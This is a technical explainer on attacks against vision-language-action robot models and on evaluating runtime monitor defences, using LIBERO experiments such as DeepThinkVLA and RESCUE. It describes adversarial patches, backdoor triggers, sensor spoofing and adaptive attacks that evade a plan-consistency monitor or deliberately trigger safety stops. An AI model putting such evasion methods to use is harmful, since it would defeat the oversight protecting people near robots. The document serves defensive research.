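# Detection-based and robustness-based defences for embodied AI: when a runtime monitor can raise success under attack

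## What defended success measures and how a monitor can change it

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the mug on the plate", into robot movements. Researchers have found many ways to attack these models and make them fail, such as placing a printed pattern in view of the camera, and have proposed two broad kinds of defence. A detection-based defence adds a runtime monitor, a program that checks the robot while it works and raises an alarm at signs of a problem. The robot then stops, starts again or does something else. A robustness-based defence changes the model so that the attack has less effect. The measure for both is how many tasks the robot still completes under attack. A monitor's effect on this number depends on how well the robot does after an alarm compared with how well it would have done had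 it carried on.

### The policy and the control loop

A policy is the rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), describes three parts that modern VLA policies share. A visual encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, a large language model combines these numbers with the instruction, and an action decoder turns the result into motor commands. The policy is written as a probability distribution π(a_t | o_≤t, l), where a_t is the action at time t, o_≤t is all observations up to that time, and l is the instruction. Observations include camera images and, on some robots, the robot's own readings of its joints and gripper (proprioception).

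Much of the security work uses OpenVLA, an open-source model with seven billion parameters. Each action is seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for whether it is open or closed. After the arm moves, the camera takes a new picture and the model chooses the next action. Errors can compound, because a wrong movement changes the next picture and the next action starts from a worse position.

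Many newer models output an action chunk, a short run of actions that the robot carries out before it takes its next observation. Li and colleagues point out that the policy therefore can't detect changes that happen during a chunk. A monitor that checks only the policy's input images can't detect them during the chunk either.

### Three success rates

Most of the experiments use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm handles household objects. Its four suites, Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, have ten tasks each, and the tasks in Long take many steps. An episode is one attempt at a task, and it counts as a success if the robot finishes within a fixed number of steps.

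Clean success is the share of episodes the robot completes when not under attack. Undefended success is the share it completes under attack with no defence running, and defended success is the share it completes under attack with the defence running. Some studies report failure rates instead, which are one minus these. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, ran each LIBERO task 50 times with OpenVLA. The model failed on 23.5% of clean episodes, which is a clean success of 76.5%, and on every episode under their most damaging attack.

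LIBERO-PRO revises the LIBERO benchmark in response to a criticism, relayed by Li and colleagues, that the original's training and test scenes are nearly identical, so scores above 90% may reflect memorisation. This problem affects absolute scores more than comparisons of defended and undefended success on the same episodes. But a monitor tuned on scenes almost the same as the test scenes will probably perform better in LIBERO than it would in a real kitchen.

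Task success also differs from the attack success rate, which measures how often the attacker achieves their goal. A robot that never moves will never knock over a glass for an attacker, but it will also never complete a task. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that defences that always refuse to act have a near-zero attack success rate but little operational value. Stopping may still be right near people or fragile objects, but it doesn't count towards defended success.

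### Four kinds of attack

The first kind changes every pixel of the camera image by a small amount, at most ε. The attacker looks for the change δ that pushes the policy's action as far as possible from the correct one. PGD-10 does this in ten steps, each following the gradient of the model's error. It is a white-box attack, meaning the attacker has full access to the model's parameters; a black-box attacker can only supply inputs and observe outputs. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, set ε to 8 of the 255 brightness levels. Success fell from 96.5% to 18.2% for OpenVLA-OFT, a faster descendant of OpenVLA, and from 93.0% to 49.8% for DeepThinkVLA, which writes out a short plan before it acts. Trinh et al. treat the attack as a worst-case diagnostic and do not claim that anyone could reproduce it with a printed object.

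An adversarial patch is visible and covers only part of the image. Wang and colleagues make one by pasting a random pattern into training images, shearing and rotating it at random, running the model, and adjusting the pattern along the gradient, over and over. Three of their objectives recur in later work:

- UADA (Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack) drives the chosen action numbers towards the far end of their permitted range.
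- UPA (Untargeted Position-aware Attack) bends the gripper's path away from its intended direction.
- TMA (Targeted Manipulation Attack) aims for a particular wrong action.

On a physical arm the success rate of a UADA patch was just over 43% in 100 trials, well below the simulated figure.

To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds corrupted demonstrations to the training data so that a trigger, such as a particular object on the table, causes the wrong behaviour. The model works normally without the trigger, so high clean success is no evidence that a model is free of backdoors.

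In the fourth kind, the attacker spoofs a sensor, for example by shining a light pattern into the camera or forging the signal a vehicle uses to work out its position. The policy may then choose an action that would be right if the sensor readings were true.

### The monitor detects and the response acts

*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) defines a monitor as a function s that, at each moment, scores everything observed and done so far, with higher scores for behaviour less like a normal run. The alarm goes off the first time the score exceeds a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful episodes in which the alarm goes off. A lower threshold catches more failures, and sooner, but also causes more false alarms.

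Their own monitor reads the internal activations of the VLA model π0.5, estimates how far the task has progressed and raises an alarm when the robot falls behind schedule. On simulated tasks it reached an AUC of 0.788, where AUC is the chance that the monitor scores a random failure higher than a random success (0.5 is guessing). These were ordinary failures, without an attacker. Alarms did not affect what the robot did, so the monitor could not change the number of completed tasks.

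The response is whatever happens after an alarm. The simplest response is to halt. The robot can also reset, abandoning the attempt and starting the task again, or run a recovery script, a fixed manoeuvre such as releasing the object and backing away before the policy resumes. Some defences repair the image by masking or filling in the suspicious region. Others alter the policy's computation, for instance by suppressing an internal feature associated with the attack, or switch to a substitute sensor that the attacker has not reached. None of these responses changes the policy's parameters.

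Several of these defences could run all the time, but running one only when a detector raises an alarm can work better. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) compares the two directly. Its defence suppresses one internal feature of the model while a detector reports a patch, and this raised task success when the patch came and went. Suppressing the same feature continuously made performance substantially worse. The detector helped by limiting suppression, which is harmful in itself, to the moments when it did more good than harm.

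### What an alarm is worth

This comparison has an exact form. Fix one attack and imagine each episode run twice from the same starting scene with the same random events, once with the defence and once without. Until an alarm goes off the two runs are identical, because the monitor only watches. (A monitor slow enough to delay the robot's actions would break this assumption.) Episodes without an alarm therefore end the same way in both runs. Let u be the success rate on those episodes. On the flagged ones, let r be the success rate with the response and c the rate that continuing would have achieved. Then:

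undefended success = P(no alarm) × u + P(alarm) × c

defended success = P(no alarm) × u + P(alarm) × r

Subtracting the first line from the second removes the unflagged episodes:

**defended success − undefended success = P(alarm) × (r − c)**

In an example with 1,000 attacked episodes, the robot would complete 500 without a defence. A monitor flags 300 of the 1,000 episodes, including 90 that would have succeeded, so P(alarm) is 300/1,000 = 0.3 and c is 90/300 = 0.3. The other 410 successes trigger no alarm, so the response to an alarm cannot affect them.

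| Success of the response on flagged episodes (r) | Successes among the 300 flagged | Total successes out of 1,000 | Change from 500 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% (halt) | 0 | 410 | −90 |
| 20% | 60 | 470 | −30 |
| 30% | 90 | 500 | 0 |
| 50% | 150 | 560 | +60 |

The monitor in this example is a reasonable detector, with 210 of its 300 alarms falling on episodes that were going to fail. Yet a response that rescues one flagged episode in five still lowers the number of successes. If a better monitor flagged 300 episodes that were all going to fail, c would be zero, and a response with the same 20% success rate would bring the total to 560. Halting would leave the total at 500. A monitor that can only halt can never raise the total, because r is then zero and the difference cannot be positive.

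The value of r depends on more than the response. It also depends on which episodes the monitor flags, how early it flags them, and whether the attack is still going on. By the time of a late flag, a dropped object may have rolled out of reach, and a reset does not remove a patch taped to the tabletop. In the example, if chance rather than the scene decides which attacked episodes fail, a fresh attempt with a full time allowance should succeed about half the time (last row of the table). If a patch defeats the policy every time, the fresh attempt would fail too, and only a response that deals with the patch could help.

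The identity is easy to apply to published results when undefended success is zero. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026, hereafter *Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*) describes a defence in which a detector triggers an intervention against patches. Success on LIBERO-Spatial under UADA was 0% without the defence and 69% with it, over 100 episodes. Because there were no undefended successes to lose, c must be zero, and the intervention raises success if it works in any episode.

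When undefended success is well above zero, c is harder to find, because a defended run doesn't show how a flagged episode would have ended without the monitor's response. Researchers can get this information by running the monitor with its response disconnected, logging the alarms and recording how those episodes end. For ordinary failures in simulation, *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) saves the complete state of the robot and policy at intervals, then restores it and tries different actions from the same point. In one case, a block slips from a loose grasp into an awkward spot. If the robot continues, it fails repeatedly until time runs out, whereas a reset completes the task sooner. The same method can also show how late in an episode a rescue is still possible.

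### An attacker who knows about the monitor

The identity compares two runs under the same attack. An adaptive attacker, who designs the attack with the defence in mind, may change the attack once a monitor is present. The total change in success is then P(alarm) × (r − c), measured on the new attack, plus the change in undefended success from the old attack to the new one, which can be positive or negative.

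A monitor can raise success even if its alarm never goes off, because the attacker may have to weaken the attack to avoid detection. Suppose that in the example the attacker has to use a milder patch to stay below the threshold, and the robot now completes 600 episodes instead of 500. The monitor has raised success by 100 episodes without ever triggering the response. An experiment that replays the old attack would not measure this benefit.

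An attacker can also evade the monitor or deliberately trigger its alarms. Trinh and colleagues tested a monitor that checks whether DeepThinkVLA's actions match its written plan. Its AUC was 0.996 against simple corruption of the plan, but 0.493, no better than guessing, against an attack built to evade it. Liu and colleagues describe attacks that exploit safety triggers to make a robot refuse or stop repeatedly. If the monitor halts the robot, such an attacker need not disturb the policy at all. In that case c is close to the clean success rate, and each alarm ends an episode that would probably have succeeded. A defended success rate therefore means little unless it is reported with what the attacker knew.

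### How often attacks happen

Most robots spend most of their time not under attack, and a monitor can raise false alarms during all of it. The identity holds for clean episodes too, with r and c measured on those. Here c is usually high, so there is much to lose. If q is the share of episodes under attack, the overall change in success is:

q × (change in attacked success) + (1 − q) × (change in clean success)

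The overall effect of a defence that raises success under attack by 60 percentage points but lowers clean success by 5 points depends on how often attacks occur. If one episode in a hundred is under attack, the gain contributes 0.6 points and the loss 4.95, so overall success falls by 4.35 points. The two effects cancel when about 7.7% of episodes are under attack.

Even a small false-alarm rate matters for the same reason. Of 10,000 episodes at a 1% attack share, 100 are under attack and 9,900 are clean. A monitor that catches every attack and flags 5% of the clean episodes produces 100 true alarms and 495 false ones. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' formula for the highest acceptable false-alarm rate contains a similar ratio, p/(1 − p), where p is the share of episodes that fail. As failures become rare, the highest acceptable rate therefore falls almost in proportion to p.

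Nobody has a good figure for q. Liu and colleagues collected 58 attack records, half of which involve cameras and other sensors, but they warn that such counts measure what researchers study, not how often attacks occur. An attacker can also choose the moment, so even if q is low on average, an attack may be likely when it would do the most harm. Where a single hijacked movement could injure someone, an operator may reasonably accept a lower overall success rate to reduce that risk.

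### Defences that need no alarm

Robustness-based defences change what the policy does when it receives attacked input. Adversarial fine-tuning, for example, trains the model further on attacked images, with the correct actions as the target. Other approaches alter the architecture, or process every image in a way that limits how much any one region can influence the action. These defences don't need to detect an attack, so an attacker can't defeat them by staying below a detection threshold, and false alarms can't trigger an unnecessary response. However, they apply to every episode, so they may lower success on clean ones. Liu and colleagues add that real attacks may differ from those in training, and that the owner of a robot running a closed commercial model may not have access to the model's parameters.

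An operator can use both kinds of defence at once, but the combined gain is not just the sum of their separate gains. A hardened policy succeeds more often when it carries on under attack, which raises c. If fine-tuning lifted success on the 300 flagged episodes from 30% to 60%, the response that worked half the time would lose 30 successful episodes instead of gaining 60.

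## A monitor that halts the robot: the DeepThinkVLA experiment

A monitor that can only halt the robot never raises success, because its r is zero. Trinh and colleagues measured how much such a monitor lowers success. They ran DeepThinkVLA on all four LIBERO suites, with five attempts at each of the 40 tasks under each of three random seeds, for a total of 600 episodes. With PGD-10 altering the camera images and no monitor running, the robot completed 299 episodes (49.8%).

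DeepThinkVLA suits monitoring because a program can read its plan. As Yin, Lin and colleagues explain in *DeepThinkVLA* (2025), the model first writes a step-by-step plan in words, then works out the motor actions with the plan as part of its input. If the instruction mentions a mug and the plan mentions a bowl, something has probably gone wrong. It is less clear how much the actions depend on the plan. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), an earlier paper by the same three authors as the monitoring experiment, describes two possibilities. The actions may depend on the content of the plan, or the plan may merely restate what the camera image already determines, in which case checking the plan is much less useful.

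### Two scores and their weighted sum

The plan score φ runs from 0 to 1, with higher values for better agreement. It adds up four keyword checks with fixed weights:

- whether the plan names the object in the instruction, out of a list of 29 (weight 0.5)
- whether direction words such as "left" or "up" fit the movement (0.2)
- whether words such as "grasp" or "release" fit the state of the gripper (0.15)
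- whether the plan is a well-formed sentence of some minimum length (0.15)

Nearly all of the score's ability to detect attacks comes from the object check. When Trinh and colleagues swapped the object in the plan for a random one, the object check had an AUC of 1.000 and the other three checks stayed at 0.500. An attack on the camera image can leave the object named in the plan unchanged, and the whole score's AUC never exceeded 0.692 against single-step image attacks. Trinh and colleagues' explanation is that the plan and the action drift together because both come from the same corrupted image. They also express this as a bound on how far the average score can move.

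They therefore added an action score, which measures how unusual each action is for the task. It starts from the Mahalanobis distance, a distance that allows for how much clean actions normally vary:

d(a) = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

Here a is the action, μ is the average clean action for that task, and Σ describes how the action's numbers vary and how they vary together. In a task where the arm rarely moves sideways, a small sideways movement gives a large distance. The monitor then converts the distance to a rank ψ among clean actions, so ψ = 0.95 means the action is further from the average than 95% of clean ones.

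The combined suspicion score at each step is:

**s = α(1 − φ) + (1 − α)ψ**

The weight α sets how much the plan contributes to the monitor's score. At α = 1 the score depends only on the plan, and at α = 0 only on the action. Suppose the plan looks fine (φ = 0.9) but the action is more unusual than 98% of clean actions. With equal weights the score is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.54. With the plan alone it is 0.1, and the monitor does not detect the problem.

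### A common false-alarm rate

Any monitor can catch more attacks by raising more alarms, so a fair comparison must fix the false-alarm rate. For each value of α, Trinh and colleagues chose the threshold at which the monitor would flag 8% of clean episodes. They set the threshold on episodes from two seeds and tested it on the third, rotating so that each seed was the test set once. Setting and testing the threshold on the same episodes would have made the false-alarm rate look better controlled than it would be in use.

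The 8% refers to whole episodes, which can last up to 300 steps, and a single suspicious step is enough to flag an episode. If the steps were independent (they aren't, so this is only a rough estimate), the monitor could raise a false alarm on only about one step in 3,600. The threshold therefore has to be very high, so the monitor misses milder signs of an attack.

The monitors' false-alarm rates matched only approximately. On the held-out episodes, the two single-score monitors flagged 3.5% and 3.7% of clean episodes, while the three mixtures flagged between 8.5% and 9.5%. This gap accounts for part of the difference in results between the single-score monitors and the mixtures.

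### The loss at each weight

Trinh and colleagues estimated the effect of halting from recordings of episodes that had run to the end, without stopping a robot. They worked out where the monitor would have raised an alarm and counted every flagged episode as not completed. The intervals in the table come from resampling the episodes 10,000 times. The last column shows c, the success rate of the flagged episodes when the robot carried on. Because r is zero, the identity gives c as the loss divided by the share of episodes flagged.

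| Weight on the plan (α) | Clean episodes flagged | Attacked episodes flagged | Defended success | Change from 49.8%, in points (95% interval) | c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (action only) | 3.5% | 19.8% | 42.2% | −7.7 (−9.8 to −5.7) | 39% |
| 0.25 | 9.5% | 40.8% | 36.7% | −13.2 (−16.0 to −10.5) | 32% |
| 0.5 | 8.5% | 27.7% | 42.2% | −7.7 (−9.8 to −5.7) | 28% |
| 0.75 | 9.0% | 23.7% | 42.8% | −7.0 (−9.2 to −5.0) | 30% |
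| 1 (plan only) | 3.7% | 4.2% | 48.8% | −1.0 (−1.8 to −0.3) | 24% |

Every change is negative. When the monitor responds by halting the robot, each episode contributes −1 if the monitor flags a success and 0 otherwise, as Trinh and colleagues point out, so the change can't be positive. The intervals therefore measure the size of the loss, and the fact that they all lie below zero is not evidence that monitors fail.

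Defended success is also a poor way to rank monitors when the response is a halt. The plan-only monitor has the best score in the table, but it flagged 4.2% of attacked episodes and 3.7% of clean ones, so it barely detected the attack. It lost little success because it rarely halted the robot. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have scored 49.8%, higher than all five.

### What the alarms were worth

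At equal weights the monitor flagged 166 of the 600 attacked episodes, and the robot had completed 46 of those, or about 28%. Among the 434 episodes without an alarm it completed 253, or 58%. Flagged episodes were about half as likely to succeed as unflagged ones, so the alarms did help predict failure.

With the same detector, threshold and false alarms, any response that completed more than 28% of the flagged tasks would therefore have turned the loss into a gain. A response that worked 40% of the time would have completed 66 of the 166 flagged episodes instead of the original 46, and defended success would have been about 53%, 3.4 points above the undefended 49.8%.

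The 28% is an average over very different suites. In a separate run of the same attack, Trinh and colleagues give alarm rates for two of them. In the Object suite, the equal-weights monitor flagged 21 of 150 episodes, and 13 of those 21 (62%) succeeded, close to the 69% success rate for unflagged episodes in that suite. In the Spatial suite, 14 of 42 flagged episodes (33%) succeeded. The break-even point for a response was therefore nearly twice as high in the Object suite as in the Spatial suite, and in the Object suite an alarm was almost no help in predicting whether the robot would fail.

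Yet the monitor was good at recognising attacked episodes in both suites, with AUCs of 0.895 and 0.903. The value of an alarm depends on how well it predicts failure, which is a different task from recognising an attack. The difference is clearer when the attack changes the plan itself. Swapping the object in DeepThinkVLA's plan lowered success only from 93.0% to about 85%, but the plan check flagged 98.9% of the attacked episodes. Halting the robot at every alarm would have left at most 1.1% of those episodes to be completed, so the defence would have caused almost all of the drop in success.

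The opposite happened with RD-VLA, another of the models Trinh and colleagues compared. The action-only monitor flagged every episode under PGD-10, but the robot would have failed all of them without the monitor too. Halting therefore doesn't change the success rate, and even a response that rarely worked would have raised it.

### A gain of 24.6 points that came from calibration

Without the common false-alarm rate, the experiment's result seemed favourable, because the equal-weights monitor's defended success was 24.6 points higher than the plan-only monitor's. But this figure only compares the two monitors. Under the halting rule, neither could make the robot complete more tasks than it would have with no monitor.

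The gap came from the plan-only monitor's threshold. Trinh and colleagues had fixed it at 0.7, which made the monitor halt between 40% and 67% of clean episodes, five to eight times the intended rate. Halting that often lowers defended success so much that almost any alternative looks good by comparison. With both thresholds set to halt 8% of clean episodes, the result reversed, and the equal-weights monitor was 6.6 points worse than the plan-only one, a shift of 31 points.

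The threshold of 0.7 had seemed reasonable because, in an earlier test, it caught every simple corruption of the plan and flagged no clean episodes. However, that test averaged the plan score over a whole episode, while the halting monitor reacts to any single step. One badly worded plan barely changes an average but is enough to trigger a halt, which is probably why the same threshold did so much harm when used for halting. Trinh and colleagues left the 24.6 points out of their main results.

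### The cost when nobody attacks

On clean episodes, the equal-weights monitor lowered success by about 8 points. The loss was 10.7 points in Object, 10.0 in Spatial, 6.7 in Long and 4.0 in Goal. The monitor flagged 51 of the 600 clean episodes, and the robot had completed 47 of those 51. That completion rate of 92% is close to the 93.0% for all clean episodes, so the monitor did no better on them than halting the robot at random.

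This monitor lowers the success rate by 7.7 points when there is an attack and by about 8 when there is none, so the overall loss is close to 8 points whatever share of episodes is attacked. Strong random noise on the camera images barely affected DeepThinkVLA, which still completed 92.7% of its tasks, but halting then lowered the success rate by a further 6.7 points on average.

### Attackers who know the scores

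The plan check did no better than guessing against an attacker who knew about it. Trinh and colleagues also tested the action score against such an attacker, using a version of PGD-10 that searches for images that mislead the policy while keeping its actions close to the clean average.

Compared with the original attack, this attack lowered the equal-weights monitor's AUC in the Object suite from 0.895 to 0.717 and success without a monitor from 68.0% to 48.7%. Halting lowered success by a further 2.7 points, to 46.0%. A monitor can in principle help by forcing the attacker to use a weaker attack, but in this suite the stealthier attack was more harmful. In the Spatial suite it was about as harmful as the original: success without a monitor was 64.0%, compared with 64.7% under the original attack.

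An attacker could use the stealthier images against an unmonitored robot too, so the 19.3-point drop in the Object suite does not count against the monitor. The drop suggests that ordinary PGD-10 was not the worst case for this policy, so 49.8% may overstate undefended success. An attacker who targeted both scores at once might do better still, but Trinh and colleagues did not test that.

### Halting to prevent harm

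One objection to judging a halt by completed tasks is that emergency stops are meant to prevent injuries and breakages, not to increase output. A robot that freezes before it sweeps a glass off the table has done something useful, even though LIBERO records a failure.

The objection is valid but limited, and it can be addressed by counting three outcomes: tasks completed, episodes that end safely without completion, and harmful failures. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots controlled by general-purpose AI models such as GPT and Claude. It labels each run as harm, safe success or safe incomplete. Harm takes precedence, so a run in which the robot carries a knife over someone's hand counts as harm even if the robot then finishes its task. The paper reports the harm rate next to the safe success rate to show whether a method that reduces harm also completes fewer tasks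 safely.

The recordings of DeepThinkVLA allow part of this count at equal weights:

| Outcome of 600 attacked episodes | No monitor | Halt on alarm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Completed | 299 | 253 |
| Stopped by the monitor | 0 | 166 |
| Ran on and failed | 301 | 181 |

Halting loses 46 completed tasks and cuts short 120 failures. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of the 120 would have done harm that the halt prevented in time. If it was one in ten, the halts prevented 12 harmful failures, and halting is worthwhile when one such failure is at least 3.8 times as bad as one uncompleted task. That ratio is easy to accept for a robot handling knives or hot pans. On the clean episodes, halting lost 47 completed tasks and cut short 4 failures, which is much harder to justify.

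Nobody knows the real proportion, because LIBERO checks only whether the task was completed. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds safety limits to LIBERO and to a simulated kitchen benchmark. They include 200 newtons of contact force, a tilt of 15 degrees for an object in the gripper and a shift of 5 millimetres for an object the robot should have left alone. Across 18,000 episodes, 58% of the failed runs and 22% of the successful ones broke at least one limit. Many of these violations would be trivial in a kitchen, and there was no attacker, so the percentages do not apply directly to DeepThinkVLA under PGD-10. They do suggest that halting a robot that is about to fail would often prevent a violation that matters, and that some of the 46 lost completions may also have involved violations.

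Timing limits what a halt can prevent. Fan and colleagues found that on LIBERO excessive force typically lasted a single control step, with little build-up beforehand. A monitor that reacts to the impact is therefore too late to prevent it. Neighbouring objects that the robot has pushed out of place also tend to stay there after the arm stops.

Halting also gives the robot fewer chances to do harm, which can make a monitor look better than it is. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the number of violations by the number of occasions on which one could have happened, such as each grasp or release of an object. A robot that is frozen half the time will drop fewer objects, but its drops per grasp may stay the same.

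### When stopping is itself unsafe

The count above treats all 166 stops alike, but stopping a robot can itself cause damage. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a robot begin a LIBERO task and then handed control to a second policy, trained not to carry out that task. When the original policy continued instead, it finished the task 99.7% of the time, and physical incidents such as dropped objects occurred in 12.1% of episodes. One of the retrained policies cut completion to 11.7% but more than doubled the rate of incidents, to 27.5%.

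Holding still was a better way to stop. The arm stays where it is and the gripper keeps its current grip. A policy trained to do this completed the forbidden task in 1.3% of episodes, with no recorded incidents. But Liu, Wang and colleagues first used a script to check whether holding was safe in each task, and left out the tasks where it wasn't. The result therefore doesn't show that holding is always safe, and it wouldn't be for an arm holding a cloth against a hot ring.

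A two-legged robot may fall over if it freezes. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) trains one policy to bring a humanoid to rest after a stop command, and separately estimates whether a safe stop is still possible from the robot's current state. A monitor could use this estimate, along with how suspicious the current step looks, to determine when to halt the robot.

Trinh and colleagues did not report the number of harmful failures, what the arm was holding at each alarm, or whether any damage came before it. In their survey of attacks on embodied agents, Liu and colleagues ask for five figures together: the gain in safety, clean success, delay, how often the monitor intervenes and how often recovery succeeds. The DeepThinkVLA experiment gives clean success, the intervention rate and a delay of only about 0.01 milliseconds per step, but not the gain in safety or the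 recovery rate. This gap is common. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), a test of monitors that compare a self-driving model's reasoning with its planned path, scored alarms against human labels but left for later work whether acting on them would make driving safer.

### A precondition for defences

Trinh and colleagues describe their result as a precondition that any workable defence must meet, and say explicitly that it doesn't prove monitors can't work. They tested two kinds of score on one model in simulation, and combined the scores only as weighted sums. They name three directions outside that scope: monitors that read the model's internal activations, training that changes the reasoning step, and attackers without full access to the model. They consider it an open question whether any of these would raise defended success above undefended success.

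The halting rule already determines the answer for two of the three. Reading internal activations may give a much better detector, and a weaker attacker may be easier to catch, but halting the robot still completes no tasks. Even a perfect detector, which flagged all 301 failures and none of the 299 successes, would leave defended success at 49.8%. Training, however, can raise the success of the policy itself.

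## A monitor that resets the task or runs a recovery script: the RESCUE experiment

A reset or a recovery script, unlike a halt, can lead to a completed task, so r can be above zero. In the RESCUE experiment, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured when these two responses are worth using. The failures came from ordinary disturbances such as altered scenes, sensor noise and imprecise movements, not from attacks. The method and arithmetic also apply to a robot under attack, but the numbers don't transfer directly.

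### Trying each response from the same moment

RESCUE saves a checkpoint of the simulator and the policy at the end of every action chunk (every 8 or 10 steps) and tries different responses from there. The experiment covered 1,562 episodes on LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Plus, which varies the images, the robot and the scene, using two VLA models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. The robot failed in 262 episodes. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues ran 128,340 further attempts, which they call branches, from the saved checkpoints.

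In each branch, the robot either carried on under the same policy or first ran a fixed script, in which it froze for eight steps, lowered and opened the gripper if it was gripping, backed away, settled, and handed control back to the policy. The script took 20 or 30 steps, which counted toward the episode's 220-step limit. RESCUE calculated the overhead of resets from the episode records instead of simulating them.

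A little random noise in the arm's movements made repeated branches differ. Each checkpoint got at least four branches per response, and up to 16 if the result was close to the criterion for success. Because four runs are too few for a precise estimate, the experiment used a cautious one, the lower quartile of the plausible success rates, instead of the raw fraction. Two successes in four runs therefore don't count as a 50% chance of success.

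### The recoverability horizon

Let Q(s_t, a) be the chance of completing the task in the remaining time if the robot uses response a from its state at step t. The recoverability horizon is the last checkpoint at which the best available response still has at least a chance τ of success:

**H = the latest t for which max over a of Q(s_t, a) ≥ τ**

If no checkpoint meets the criterion, the episode has no horizon. With τ = 0.5, the number of failed episodes that had one depended heavily on the response:

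| Policy and tasks | Failed episodes | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable with the script |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Plus | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with moderate movement noise, LIBERO-Spatial | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with strong movement noise, LIBERO-Spatial | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first row, 34 of the 66 failures were recoverable if the robot could choose the better response at each checkpoint, compared with 14 if it could only continue. The script also gave a monitor more time, moving the horizon later by a median of 40 steps among the 13 failures recoverable either way.

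In the last two rows, where Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had weakened the policies by adding noise to the robot's movements, the script made results worse. This is probably because such failures are largely due to chance, so another try from the same point often works, and the script only uses up time and lets go of objects. The LIBERO-Plus failures look more systematic. When the added noise was switched off for 61 of them, continuing never succeeded from any checkpoint, but the script still made 31 recoverable.

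A policy's ordinary success rate poorly predicts how well it will do when it resumes control after a recovery script. In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started policies partway through a task, just after something had gone wrong. One policy completed 98.8% of LIBERO tasks from the normal start but only 48.0% from these states, while π0.5 completed fewer from the normal start (94.2%) but more from these states (64.4%). The researchers chose states of intermediate difficulty, so the comparison between policies is more informative than the size of either drop.

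The horizon also depends on the time allowed. In a separate check on π0.5, giving each branch a fresh time allowance changed whether 29 of 55 failures counted as recoverable. The chance of recovery also doesn't always fall as an episode goes on. In 8 of 20 more heavily sampled episodes, the script's chance of success rose and fell by more than random variation would explain, for instance because the arm was briefly in a good position to let go.

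Alarms often came too late. For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, the median horizon was step 44 for continuing and step 64 for the script. In failed episodes, a monitor that checked for lack of progress raised its alarm at step 133 on average. But a late alarm doesn't prove that the monitor is bad, because an alarm at a random moment would also have come after the horizon in about 73% of the recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures.

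### What a reset saves and what it costs

RESCUE evaluates resetting by how long the robot takes to complete a task and how many resets it needs, instead of by success rate. It assumes that the robot keeps trying until it succeeds. Without a monitor, the robot runs each attempt until time is up, then resets and tries again. Every task is eventually completed, so an alarm can only change the time and the number of resets.

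Allowing one retry and counting completed tasks would make the monitor look much better. The lack-of-progress monitor flagged 87.9% of failures and 7.25% of successes, and 13.7% of episodes failed. About 18% of episodes therefore triggered an alarm, and about 34% of those alarms (c) were in episodes that succeeded. If a fresh attempt succeeds 86% of the time regardless of what happened before, the identity gives a gain of about 9.5 percentage points, from 86.3% to 95.8%. But a robot with no monitor would reach 98.1% if it got a second attempt whenever it ran out of time, so the gain comes from the extra attempt and doesn't require the monitor.

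The cost model has one unit, the reset. Each step costs c_t, set so that a typical successful episode costs a tenth of a reset. In OpenVLA-OFT's LIBERO-Plus episodes the median success took 97 steps, so c_t = 0.1/97 ≈ 0.00103. Let p be the share of attempts that fail, T_s the average length of a success and T_f the length of a failure. Without a monitor, the expected cost of completing a task, C, satisfies:

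C = (1 − p) × c_t T_s + p × (c_t T_f + 1 + C)

A failed attempt costs its running time, a reset and then the whole expected cost again. Solving for C gives:

**C = c_t T_s + [p/(1 − p)] × (1 + c_t T_f)**

With p = 0.1372, T_f = 220 and T_s of about 99, C is 0.297 resets per completed task.

The monitor changes this cost in two ways. If it stops a failing attempt at step t_d, it saves the remaining running time, c_t(T_f − t_d). It doesn't save the reset, because the robot would have needed that anyway. If it stops an attempt that would have succeeded, it adds a reset and a new attempt, at a cost of 1 + C, less the running time cut off. Let d be the share of failures it catches, f the share of successes it flags, t_fa the average step of a false alarm and T_fa the average length those flagged successes would have had. Savings and losses are equal when:

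p × d × c_t(T_f − t_d) = (1 − p) × f × [1 + C + c_t(t_fa − T_fa)]

Solving for f gives the break-even false-alarm rate:

**f\* = [p/(1 − p)] × d × c_t(T_f − t_d) / [1 + C + c_t(t_fa − T_fa)]**

For the lack-of-progress monitor, t_fa was 61.9 and T_fa was 116. A correct alarm saved 87 steps, equivalent to 0.090 resets, and a false alarm lost the equivalent of 1.24 resets. One false alarm therefore cancelled the savings from about 14 correct ones. The break-even rate was 1.01%, and the monitor's actual rate was 7.25%.

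Out of 1,000 attempts, that monitor would stop about 121 failures and 63 successes. The correct alarms would save 10.8 resets' worth of time, and the false ones would waste 77.7. Dividing the net loss of 66.9 by the 800 tasks still completed gives about 0.084 resets per task. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found nearly the same figure, 0.0835, by adding up the time saved and wasted in the actual episodes.

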